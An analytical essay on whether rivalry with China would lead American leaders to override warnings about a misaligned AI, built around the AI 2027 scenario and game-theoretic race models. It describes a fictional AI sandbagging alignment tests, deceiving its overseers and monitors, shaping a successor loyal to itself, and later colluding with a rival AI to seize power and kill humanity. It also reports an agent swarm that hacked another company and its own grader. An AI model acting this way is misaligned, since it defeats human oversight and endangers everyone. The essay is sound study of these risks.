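# Would rivalry with China lead American leaders to override warnings about a misaligned AI?

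## The decision in AI 2027 and what counts as overriding a warning

*AI 2027* is a forecast of the near future of artificial intelligence, written as a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published it in April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, a research group that Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, directs. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 as its AI systems gradually take over AI research. By October 2027, the company and its government overseers have signs that their best system is working against them, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. The overseers must decide whether to keep using the system or stop, and the story has a separate ending for each choice.

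Real executives and officials could face a version of this decision, so it matters how likely they would be to carry on despite the warning, and how much rivalry with China would explain that choice.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers did not intend, possibly while hiding it. This can happen because developers train a large neural network on examples and rewards and then watch how it behaves, rather than writing its goals directly. A safety warning is evidence or expert judgement, given to those in charge, that a particular model may be dangerously misaligned. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build more capable AI, which can shorten each further step. The American lead is the time, in months, that Chinese developers would need to match the best American models.

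### The branch point

The suspect system is Agent-4, which OpenBrain is running in its data centres by September 2027. A single copy is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies run at about fifty times human thinking speed. A shortage of computing power for experiments limits them, but they still make a year's worth of algorithmic progress (better training methods rather than more chips) every week. Agent-4 also handles the company's cybersecurity.

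Agent-4 is misaligned because of what its training rewarded. The Spec, a written document, sets out how OpenBrain's models should behave, including that they should be honest. But the training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and outside a narrow range of checkable questions, it rewarded answers that merely looked honest as much as honest ones. AI 2027 compares Agent-4 to a chief executive who obeys regulations only as far as he must. Agent-4 plans to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than follow the Spec.

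The safety team's evidence against Agent-4 comes from several kinds of test. When the older Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, their performance on some alignment tasks improves. Noise should make a model worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 was putting effort into doing those tasks badly. The team also uses probes, which are detectors trained on examples of bad behaviour to recognise similar patterns inside the network. These keep firing for deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. The team has also deliberately built misaligned models and found that OpenBrain's methods could neither reliably detect the misalignment nor train it away.

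This evidence is inconclusive. Probes give false alarms, and Agent-4 has an innocent reason to think about deception, since part of its job is research on preventing it. The purpose-built models show that scheming could survive training, not that it has. Less worried colleagues add that Agent-3 monitors Agent-4 on secure machines, so even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little damage. AI 2027 tells readers that the safety team is right, but the people who have to decide don't know that. In their notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland call it very plausible that a real company would miss this kind of scheming altogether.

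OpenBrain's leaders are interested but do not act. Then a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times. Congress sends subpoenas, foreign governments demand a pause, and the White House expands its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee that includes several government employees and OpenBrain's leaders. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the Chinese competitor, is only two months behind. Slowing down would give up the lead unless the United States sabotaged the Chinese project, probably by military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive, feigning neutrality, offers a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and better monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

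The vote is 6–4 in both endings, for continuing internal use of Agent-4 in one and for slowing down to reassess in the other. Two members changing sides would reverse either decision. AI 2027 attributes the vote to slow down to public pressure and the members' own fears, but the evidence and the gap with China are identical in both endings.

### How each ending follows

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes after the vote to continue, and the warning signs go away. The fixes have not worked, and Agent-4 has only become more careful. By November 2027 it has built Agent-5, which gives the committee reassuring evidence and suppresses anything alarming. Officials come to depend on its advice. Over the next two years both countries hand factories and weapons over to their AI systems. In 2029 the two sides' systems arrange what looks like a peace deal between the governments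 but is a bargain between the systems themselves. Once the AI has enough robots to do without people, it kills humanity with a biological weapon.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain at first leaves Agent-4 running but cuts off the shared memory its copies use to coordinate, and brings in dozens of outside researchers. They question isolated older versions of the model about its past work and get contradictory lies, so the company shuts it down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read, but is less capable. It speeds up AI research about 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, and by December DeepCent has caught up. OpenBrain recovers because the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law giving him powers over private industry, to move rival American companies' computing power to OpenBrain, which then has five times as much as DeepCent.

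This ending includes a second, often forgotten decision. In April 2028 OpenBrain has a superintelligent system whose safety case was written mostly by AIs. The staff are divided, and some beg for more time. The company goes ahead because DeepCent is close behind. In the story the gamble succeeds, and humans (or at least the small committee in charge) keep control.

### What kind of forecast it is

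AI 2027 states that its aim is predictive accuracy and that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation". Its authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, which are role-played crises like those militaries use, and on comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed to them the most plausible continuation. They wrote the slowdown ending later, as an attempt to find a hopeful outcome from the same starting point. They think slowing down is the better choice at the fork, but they would not recommend either path as a whole. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that they have since called for a different course, an international deal that would spread the development of superintelligence over many years and include a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China.

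In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained that he and his co-authors chose what they thought most likely on the large points, such as misalignment and government involvement, and then had to fill in details that were individually improbable. He recalled putting the probability of the particular goals they gave the AI at perhaps 10% or 20%. The 6–4 vote is the same kind of detail. The scenario is a detailed hypothesis about how leaders would behave, and it adds no evidence beyond the reasons behind it.

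The forecast dates have shifted since AI 2027 was published. In April 2025 its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, then estimated that progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The forecasts began to shorten in spring 2026, when AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than its entire staff of programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated that reality was moving at 70–90% of the story's speed. They also acknowledged that, as far as they could tell, China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, which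 the story has it doing in mid-2026.

The largest change came in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning a system that a company would choose over the best human research team working without AI. They want the industry to pause, or at least to slow the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up.

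Others were less sure after the same month's news. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of such a system in 2027 at a little under 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cited OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real tasks that AI could complete grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario implied. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, and that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure. The disagreement affects estimates of how soon leaders might face the decision, but it has little bearing on what they would do, since the authors' current forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down.

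### Four decisions, and two kinds of use

"Carrying on" can mean several things, and people who seem to disagree about what leaders would do may only be using the phrase differently.

Leaders override a safety warning when they hear it and still train or use the suspect model on much the same schedule. This clearly happens in the race ending of AI 2027, where the committee listens to the researchers, OpenBrain edits the Spec and retrains Agent-4 a little, and Agent-4 goes back to designing its successor. In a partial response, leaders continue with the model but add monitoring, limits or a short delay. The chief executive's compromise was nominally a partial response, but it became an override because the fixes removed the symptoms without constraining the model. Cutting off the shared memory in the slowdown ending is a better example of a partial response, because Agent-4 keeps working but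 its copies have to send each other messages in English that weaker models can check.

A pause stops the training or use of the suspect model until a stated condition is met. The safety team proposes one when it asks OpenBrain to shelve Agent-4 pending further tests and go back to Agent-3. Permanent withdrawal means retiring the model for good, which the scenario never quite shows. OpenBrain does shut Agent-4 down in the slowdown ending, but according to a footnote by Kokotajlo and Lifland, it then enlists Agent-4's help to train the replacement because unassisted humans have little chance of keeping up. In a clean withdrawal, OpenBrain would delete Agent-4's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) and rebuild from an older model without Agent-4's help.

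All four decisions concern any use of the model, including internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model for its own work, such as AI research, without public release. OpenBrain does not sell Agent-4 to anyone before the vote. Earlier in the story, it withholds Agent-2 from the public because the model is dangerous, but uses it for AI research, as it had wanted to do anyway. Britain's AI safety institute had an agreement to see models before deployment, but it isn't told about Agent-2 because the agreement covered only external deployment. A company can therefore announce that it is holding back a dangerous model and still be overriding a warning. If the danger is that a misaligned model will shape its own successor, withholding it from the public does not remove that danger while the company still uses it for AI research.

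### Would they carry on, and would China be the reason?

Whether leaders would override a warning and whether rivalry with China would cause them to are separate questions, and the second is harder. The first depends on how often leaders who had received a warning would override it. The second depends on how that compares with how often the same leaders, with the same evidence about the same model, would override it if no Chinese developer were close. Suppose, for illustration, that they would override it eight times in ten with a close Chinese rival and seven times in ten without one. Leaders would very probably carry on, but rivalry would explain little of that. If the second figure were two in ten, rivalry would explain most of it.

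*AI 2027* cannot supply the comparison, since DeepCent is two months behind in both endings. It does suggest what else would have to stay fixed. The first argument against stopping is that the evidence is inconclusive, and people could argue that just as easily if China had no AI industry. The company's leaders and the defence officials involved would also lose much of their own power by slowing down. The original story also places American competitors three to nine months behind OpenBrain. A later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), has two of them only one month behind, which would give a chief executive reason to fear being overtaken even without a Chinese rival.

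China also shapes events before the committee's debate. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027, and the theft brings military and intelligence staff into OpenBrain's security team. Fear of Chinese hacking is one reason the company lets Agent-4 run its cybersecurity. Without China, the committee might be deciding about a less entrenched system, perhaps with fewer officials present.

The hardest episode to fit into a simple account of rivalry's role comes after the vote, in the race ending. DeepCent has slipped to three months behind, and China's leader, frightened by his own experts' warnings about misalignment, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees to carry on. Race pressure, the push to continue for fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage, does not explain this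 refusal very well unless the president assumes that China would cheat. The wish to win explains it better. Since that wish still requires a rival, the refusal is consistent with China being a cause, but it counts against the idea that American leaders would stop if only China did too.

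## The view that leaders would carry on

Kokotajlo and his co-authors considered the race ending of *AI 2027* more likely, and others who worry about misaligned AI expect leaders to act similarly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who like Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, argued in 2024 that if China were only two months behind, the United States would almost certainly race on with no margin for safety. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (2025), Greenblatt predicted that companies probably would not pause even if they believed their work carried a 5% chance each year of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner both consider such behaviour dangerous. Greenblatt is more ambivalent, because he thinks a company that is notably more careful than its rivals may do more good by keeping up with them.

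The view that leaders would carry on rests on four claims about the situation they would face. The evidence of misalignment would be ambiguous, the loss from falling behind China would look certain and near, the people deciding would lose power by stopping, and the suspect model would be the source of the American lead.

### The leaders' position

A warning would probably arrive before anyone had proof, as it does at OpenBrain. The company is also used to discounting signs of trouble. It generally assumes that its alignment methods work well enough in practice unless someone proves otherwise, and it has ignored its AI lie detectors because they gave so many false alarms. Greenblatt expects real companies to have the same problem, because estimates of whether a model is scheming will depend heavily on what people believed beforehand. Even if all the tests came out well, he could imagine lowering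 his own estimate only to about 3%. A sceptic could presumably remain unconvinced after a worrying result.

The danger of falling behind would seem much clearer. By August 2027 in the story, White House officials believe they must keep developing more capable AI or lose catastrophically to China. They plan to seize other American companies' data centres if the lead is in danger, and they ask the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese ones. A much smaller group plans for an AI going rogue, which officials consider unlikely. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents the same reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. A country that pauses alone loses security relative to its rival, and so accepts an immediate risk of defeat to reduce a prospective risk of misalignment.

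American politicians already describe the stakes this way. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They oppose racing, and they think policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which could lead them to underestimate the danger of a rogue AI. But the same disbelief ought to make leaders less afraid of China building superintelligence first, and it is not obvious which fear would shrink more.

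Stopping would also hurt the decision-makers personally. OpenBrain's American competitors lobby for rules to slow it down, and its good standing with the president protects it. A chief executive who stopped voluntarily would give those competitors the slowdown they want. Greenblatt thinks a company would need many years to show with high confidence that its most powerful systems were safe, and that a pause that long would end its chances of competing. He observes that companies strongly avoid destroying themselves by default. These pressures would exist even without competition from China.

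Finally, the model under suspicion is doing most of the research. OpenBrain would lose most of its workforce by shelving Agent-4, whereas a drug company that withdraws a drug loses the sales. In August, before Agent-4 arrives, OpenBrain's AIs multiply its research speed by 25, and DeepCent's AIs multiply DeepCent's by 10. Agent-4 raises OpenBrain's figure to about 50. Going back to Agent-3 might therefore have kept OpenBrain moving faster than DeepCent for a while. The argument for carrying on is weak here because the company's leaders treat shelving one model as if it meant halting all progress.

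### How much margin a lead gives

Aschenbrenner argues that developers may need to slow down at critical moments in an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast recursive self-improvement. They might, for example, delay for six months to check their systems, or divert much of their computing power to alignment research. A country with a two-year lead could delay for six months and still be a year and a half ahead, while a country with a two-month lead would end up four months behind.

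He also thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive militarily, because AI systems might go from roughly human-level to far more capable in that time. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons 20 or 30 years more advanced destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people. Leaders who expected something similar would be very reluctant to give up even a short lead. He doesn't think a treaty would help in a tight race, because each side could gain so much by secretly breaking it.

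He proposes lengthening the American lead, mainly by securing American laboratories against theft, and then offering China a deal once it clearly cannot win. This would let the United States pause without losing its lead, but leaders would still have to choose to give up part of that lead, which the president refuses to do in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

### A threshold for carrying on

A simple rule shows how these considerations combine. Let p be the leader's estimate of the chance that carrying on ends in catastrophe, and C the cost of that catastrophe. Let r be the chance that a pause hands the lead to China, and L the cost of losing it. Suppose for now that a pause completely removes the risk from the American model. Carrying on then has an expected cost of pC, and pausing has an expected cost of rL. A leader who wants the smaller expected cost carries on when

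pC < rL

Dividing both sides by C gives the level of risk, p*, below which the leader carries on:

p* = rL/C

Suppose the leader rates the harm of a catastrophe at 10 and the harm of a Chinese lead at 4. If r is 0.3, then p* is 0.3 × 4/10, or 0.12, and the leader carries on at any risk below 12%. If r is 0.05, p* is 0.02, and the leader stops once the risk passes 2%.

The numbers are invented, but they help show how much rivalry explains. In Aschenbrenner's terms, the higher value of r might describe a close race and the lower one a comfortable lead. A leader who put the risk at 8% would carry on in the close race but pause with the comfortable lead, so rivalry would account for the choice. At 1% the same leader would carry on in both cases, and at 20% would pause in both. China's closeness would change the decision only if the leader's estimate after the warning was between 2% and 12%.

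A few details change the threshold a good deal:

- The leader may lose the lead without pausing. Rendall and colleagues point out that there is no guarantee the United States would win a race, so r should include only the extra chance of losing that the pause creates. If China had a 10% chance of overtaking anyway and a 40% chance after a pause, r would be 0.3.
- People disagree about L compared with C. Aschenbrenner writes that the free world's survival is at stake. A leader who thought Chinese dominance as bad as the catastrophe would have a threshold of 30% when r is 0.3. One who counted human extinction as 100 units, against 4 for a Chinese lead, would stop at 1.2%.
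- A pause may remove only part of the danger. If six months of work reduced the risk from 20% to 15%, the pause would have bought five percentage points, which is less than the 12 needed to justify it. This leader would carry on with a model that had a one in five chance of causing a catastrophe.
- The deciders may count their own losses. If stopping cost them 0.8 units in power and money, the threshold would rise by eight percentage points, and it would rise by just as much with no Chinese rival.

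The rule also needs a term for what China does next. Let s be the chance that China's own AI causes the catastrophe after an American pause. The expected cost of pausing becomes rL + sC, so the threshold rises by exactly s:

p* = rL/C + s

With r at 0.3 and s at 0.1, the leader now carries on at any risk below 22%. (This counts the lost lead as a cost even where the catastrophe has made it irrelevant. Leaving out those cases gives 18%.)

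### When both sides' AIs are dangerous

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes the fear of China's AI to its limit. Two countries are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which could do any intellectual work that people can. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π its system is aligned, and it gains a prize V. Otherwise both countries suffer ruin, at a cost D. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are:

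Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The ruin term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares leading with following. The country deploys whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is. Considered on its own, deployment is worthwhile only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, because a country there deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. For example, if π is 0.8, I is 1 and D is 50, a country deploys once the prize exceeds 1.25, but deployment is worthwhile only when the prize exceeds 13.75. Doubling D, the loss from ruin, raises the second threshold to 26.25 and leaves the first unchanged.

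In the threshold rule, this means that s equals p. The catastrophe is as likely if America waits as if it goes first, so pC and sC cancel and any harm from losing the lead is reason enough to carry on. If American leaders think China is more careless than they are, s is larger than p, and the worse the catastrophe would be, the stronger the case for going first. Tan calls this the saviour premium and finds the same reasoning in how Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI have justified their companies' work.

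Tan concludes that even a disaster short of extinction would not stop the race, because the prize for winning would still be there. This conclusion depends on China going ahead at the same risk whatever America does. Tan contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misalignment would exceed the first mover's gain. In that model, countries choose whether to race before the race begins, whereas in Tan's they are already racing and take each other's acceleration for granted.

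The content of the warning also matters. Evidence of a fault specific to Agent-4 would raise p and might leave s unchanged, which would give leaders a reason to stop. Evidence that no developer's training methods can prevent scheming would raise both p and s. By Tan's logic, the more general and alarming warning could have less effect on the decision.

### Trading safety for speed

Leaders can also respond to a rival by taking fewer precautions without abandoning them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models this choice as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level q between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus q, and the team with the highest score builds its AI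 first. That AI succeeds with probability q and causes a disaster with probability 1 − q.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity therefore plays the same part as the ratio L/C (0.4 in the example) in the threshold rule. A high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

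Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own alone. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all choose the same q, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth qe, so the team gains εqe/μ. But it has added a risk ε to the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, at a cost of ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

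q = μ/(en)

as long as μ is less than en. Above that, every team chooses complete safety. More enmity reduces safety because beating the others is worth more. Adding teams reduces it because each team is less likely to have won anyway, and so has less to lose by making its own AI riskier.

If the teams know one another's capabilities, only the gap between the best two matters. The best team chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is the gap, because at that level the second team has no reason to try to overtake it by taking more risk. This puts Aschenbrenner's margin into a formula. With e at 0.4, a gap of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.25, and a gap of 0.4 allows complete safety.

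The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but full information is safer than partial information when enmity is low. Extra teams generally increase the danger, but they can reduce it if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

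A later model suggests that knowing more about a rival can encourage restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms continually adjust their speed, and the danger depends on how far the leading firm's capability exceeds a steadily rising safety threshold. Greater danger, faster safety research and more patience all favour pacing over racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) summarises a further result from Fudenberg and Koh's work, that pacing is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. This is probably because each firm needs to see that the other is holding back. American leaders might therefore take more risks if they learned that DeepCent was two months behind, but show more restraint if they could watch it slow down.

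These models don't require the rival to be Chinese. They would apply equally well to OpenBrain's close American competitors in the later AI Futures Project scenario. China adds a competitor, probably one that American leaders feel more hostile toward. Gan also separates the contest for first place from two other causes of racing, impatience and disregard for the harm to others. A developer with no rivals could still be impatient or careless.

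### Leaders who do not calculate

The main objection to the threshold rule is that it assumes that leaders calculate and that p, r and s vary independently, when in practice the three would move together.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) explain why p and r are related. An intelligence explosion could quickly give one country a decisive advantage, but it would also make losing control of the AI more likely. Carrying on therefore becomes more dangerous under the same conditions that make a pause more harmful to a country's position in the race. Suppose that faster progress raises r from 0.05 to 0.3, and the threshold from 2% to 12%. If it also raises the risk of catastrophe from 4% to 20%, the leader should pause both before and after the change. A leader who updated r but kept the old 4% estimate would carry on, because 4% is below the new threshold.

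This is a serious problem for anyone who infers from a tight race alone that leaders would carry on. The rule still works if a leader estimates all three quantities for the same situation, taking into account how China would respond to the same warning. If the evidence frightened Beijing into slowing down, r and s would both fall. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a model in which self-interest can instead lead countries to a moratorium. It assumes that racing carries a 15% chance of disaster. Under the threshold rule, a leader facing that risk, with r at 0.3 and s at zero, would carry on only if losing to China were more than half as bad as the disaster.

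Real leaders may not weigh the costs at all. OpenBrain's executives persuade themselves that their quick fixes have worked, and never decide that a 12% risk is acceptable. This still supports the prediction that leaders would carry on, but they would do so after adjusting their estimate of p to suit the decision. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence that a competitor's position affects its choices, though the experiment was short and stylised, and players risked their own prospects rather than everyone's. Its finding about those who are behind also fits DeepCent better than OpenBrain, unless the fear of being overtaken has the same effect as being overtaken.

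Greenblatt expects at least some companies to pause if their leaders thought the risk was above 50%, but he thinks that belief might require extremely clear evidence, such as earlier AIs caught trying to escape and no plausible solution in sight. In the worked example, with r at 0.3, a threshold of 50% would require s to be 0.38, which is higher than the chance of China taking the lead at all. Leaders who continued up to that threshold would have to fear a Chinese lead much more than the example assumes, or have other reasons to continue. Greenblatt's own explanation is mostly about competition between companies.

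A committee complicates the calculation further, because its members would stop at different levels of risk. In a vote as close as the one in *AI 2027*, the outcome depends on the few members whose estimates of the risk are near their own thresholds.

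## The view that a credible warning would stop them

A country that loses control of its most powerful AI has lost the race, whatever its rival does. A leader who believed the warning might therefore shelve Agent-4, even with DeepCent two months behind. The leader would do this to keep the country safe, which is also why other leaders would carry on.

### Why stopping could serve the leaders' own interests

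An AI is useful as a weapon only if it does what its owner wants. Rendall and colleagues accept that a state with superintelligence might dominate all the others, but they point out that an escaped superintelligence might dominate them itself. If Agent-5 is going to serve Agent-4, the president gains nothing by having it before China has an equivalent. But a misaligned model can be very useful in the meantime, as Agent-4 is, so leaders would have to give up a benefit they could see because of a betrayal that hadn't happened yet.

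The owner is also the easiest target. Agent-4 runs on OpenBrain's computers and guards its network, so OpenBrain is the first organisation it can deceive or sabotage. Real incidents have fit this pattern less well. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the swarm also tried to hack the system that was grading its work. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, which would hurt everyone, including its owner.

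Security officials might take the threat of a misaligned AI more seriously than executives would, because guarding against disloyal insiders is part of their job. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026), China's spy chief warned in September that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control, and an American official said this matched private thinking in Beijing. The American evidence is more mixed. Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, reports that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The order suggests that the government can act quickly against a leading model, but restricting foreign access does not address misalignment. Goldstein also mentions reports that Anthropic engineers were helping the National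 Security Agency with offensive cyber operations. If the agency relies on a model for those operations, it has a reason to keep using it.

Fear of losing can also persuade a military to give up some control. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand", a precedent for automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

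The last part of the argument is that an AI that escaped from a data centre in either country could harm China and the United States equally, so each would gain by stopping if the other stopped too. Shared danger isn't enough to make them stop, because their decisions also depend on what each expects the other to do. In Tan's model, both countries face the same ruin and race anyway.

### The Manhattan Trap

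Katzke and Futerman (2024) give the fullest version of this argument in *The Manhattan Trap*. The title refers to proposals for an American superintelligence project modelled on the Manhattan Project. They accept two assumptions that the case for racing depends on, and argue that the same assumptions make racing self-defeating. They don't estimate how likely anyone is to lose control of a superintelligence.

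The first assumption is that superintelligence would give whoever built it a decisive military advantage. The advantage would have to arrive suddenly, because rivals could match or disrupt a gradual improvement, and it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence, or a rival could still threaten to retaliate. The second assumption is that governments are rational, understand the stakes and care most about survival. A government that didn't understand what superintelligence could do would have no reason to race for it.

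If both assumptions hold, an American project could provoke a war. China would expect to be defenceless once the project succeeded, so it would have reason to attack the data centres and chip factories beforehand. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this risk:

- China might not understand the stakes. But then it wouldn't be racing either, and the United States would have no need to.
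- The United States might keep the project secret, which is unlikely when it needs enormous data centres.
- China might expect to win. The race would then be so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety.

China might also steal the research instead of attacking, in which case the American lead would disappear.

The assumptions make losing control both worse and more likely. An AI that could defeat every other military could presumably defeat its owner's as well. It would also have to improve extremely quickly to stay ahead of every rival AI. Methods that controlled one generation might fail on the next, and developers would have little time to invent new ones. A race would also draw resources away from that work.

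Even a project that avoided war and kept control of its AI could end American democracy. Whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have the same decisive advantage over the rest of the country. This is a good reason for citizens to oppose a race, but a weaker one for OpenBrain's committee to stop, because its members might expect to be in control.

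Katzke and Futerman concede that a rational government could still go ahead. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds, as it would under the threshold rule. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building one to, say, 5% would reverse the decision. Their case for restraint thus depends on each government having some reason to trust the other.

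It also depends on governments wanting security more than supremacy, unlike the president in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

### Two games with different answers

In a prisoner's dilemma, a country races whatever its rival does. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, it prefers to hold back if its rival also holds back, and races only if it expects the rival to race.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, derive both games from one formula. The first country to build AGI receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs also fall by c, which represents dangers such as losing control. Holding back means developing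 AGI at a more careful pace rather than pausing.

Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. If c is 1, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. The American payoff comes first in each cell:

| c = 1 | China holds back | China races |
|---|---:|---:|
| **US holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **US races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

The United States gets more by racing in either column, and China's position is the same. They end up with 5 each, although they could have had 6. If c is 4, the payoffs form a trust dilemma:

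| c = 4 | China holds back | China races |
|---|---:|---:|
| **US holds back** | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The United States now does better by holding back if China does too, but it should still race if China races. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable outcomes, and each country prefers mutual restraint.

Mutual restraint becomes stable when c exceeds what a country gains by racing against a rival that holds back. That gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B), or 2 in this example. A credible warning could therefore make restraint stable, for instance if both governments had thought that c was 1 and the evidence about Agent-4 convinced them that it was 4.

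But the warning would have to convince both governments. Suppose only Washington raised its estimate to 4. China would still use the first table, so it would race whatever the United States did. The United States would then choose between 0 and 2 in the second table, and would race too. As Abraham and colleagues conclude, cooperation needs a shared assessment of the risk and some way to check what the other side is doing.

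### How sure each side has to be

A country can have reason to hold back without being certain that the other will. In the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman use, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let q be the chance that China holds back. Holding back is worth 10q to the United States, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). Holding back is better whenever q is more than 1/9, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman can therefore argue that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. The threshold is this low because they assign a very large reward to mutual restraint. With the payoffs in the second table above, the United States would need to be more than 50% sure that China would hold back.

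*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, calculates that the race becomes a trust dilemma once the chance of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from a catastrophe. If a leader thinks a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as victory would be good, the threshold is 10%. The formula leaves out the harm from losing the race because it covers only the choice of whether to race a rival that has already stopped. That harm does affect how sure a country must be that its rival has stopped.

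The post is partly a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who thinks that deterrence would fail unless the risk of catastrophe were well above 50%. He argues that a country that held back could not retaliate once its rival switched on a working superintelligence. Under the post's formula, the threshold would be above 50% only if leaders considered a catastrophe less bad than victory was good.

Some leaders might even stop alone. In the model from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, each country either pauses or races with a 15% risk of disaster. Suppose the countries are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology (σ = 0.1). The model's formulas then imply that each country would pause alongside the other if a disaster were more than about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Each would pause alone if a disaster were more than about 8.9 times as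 bad.

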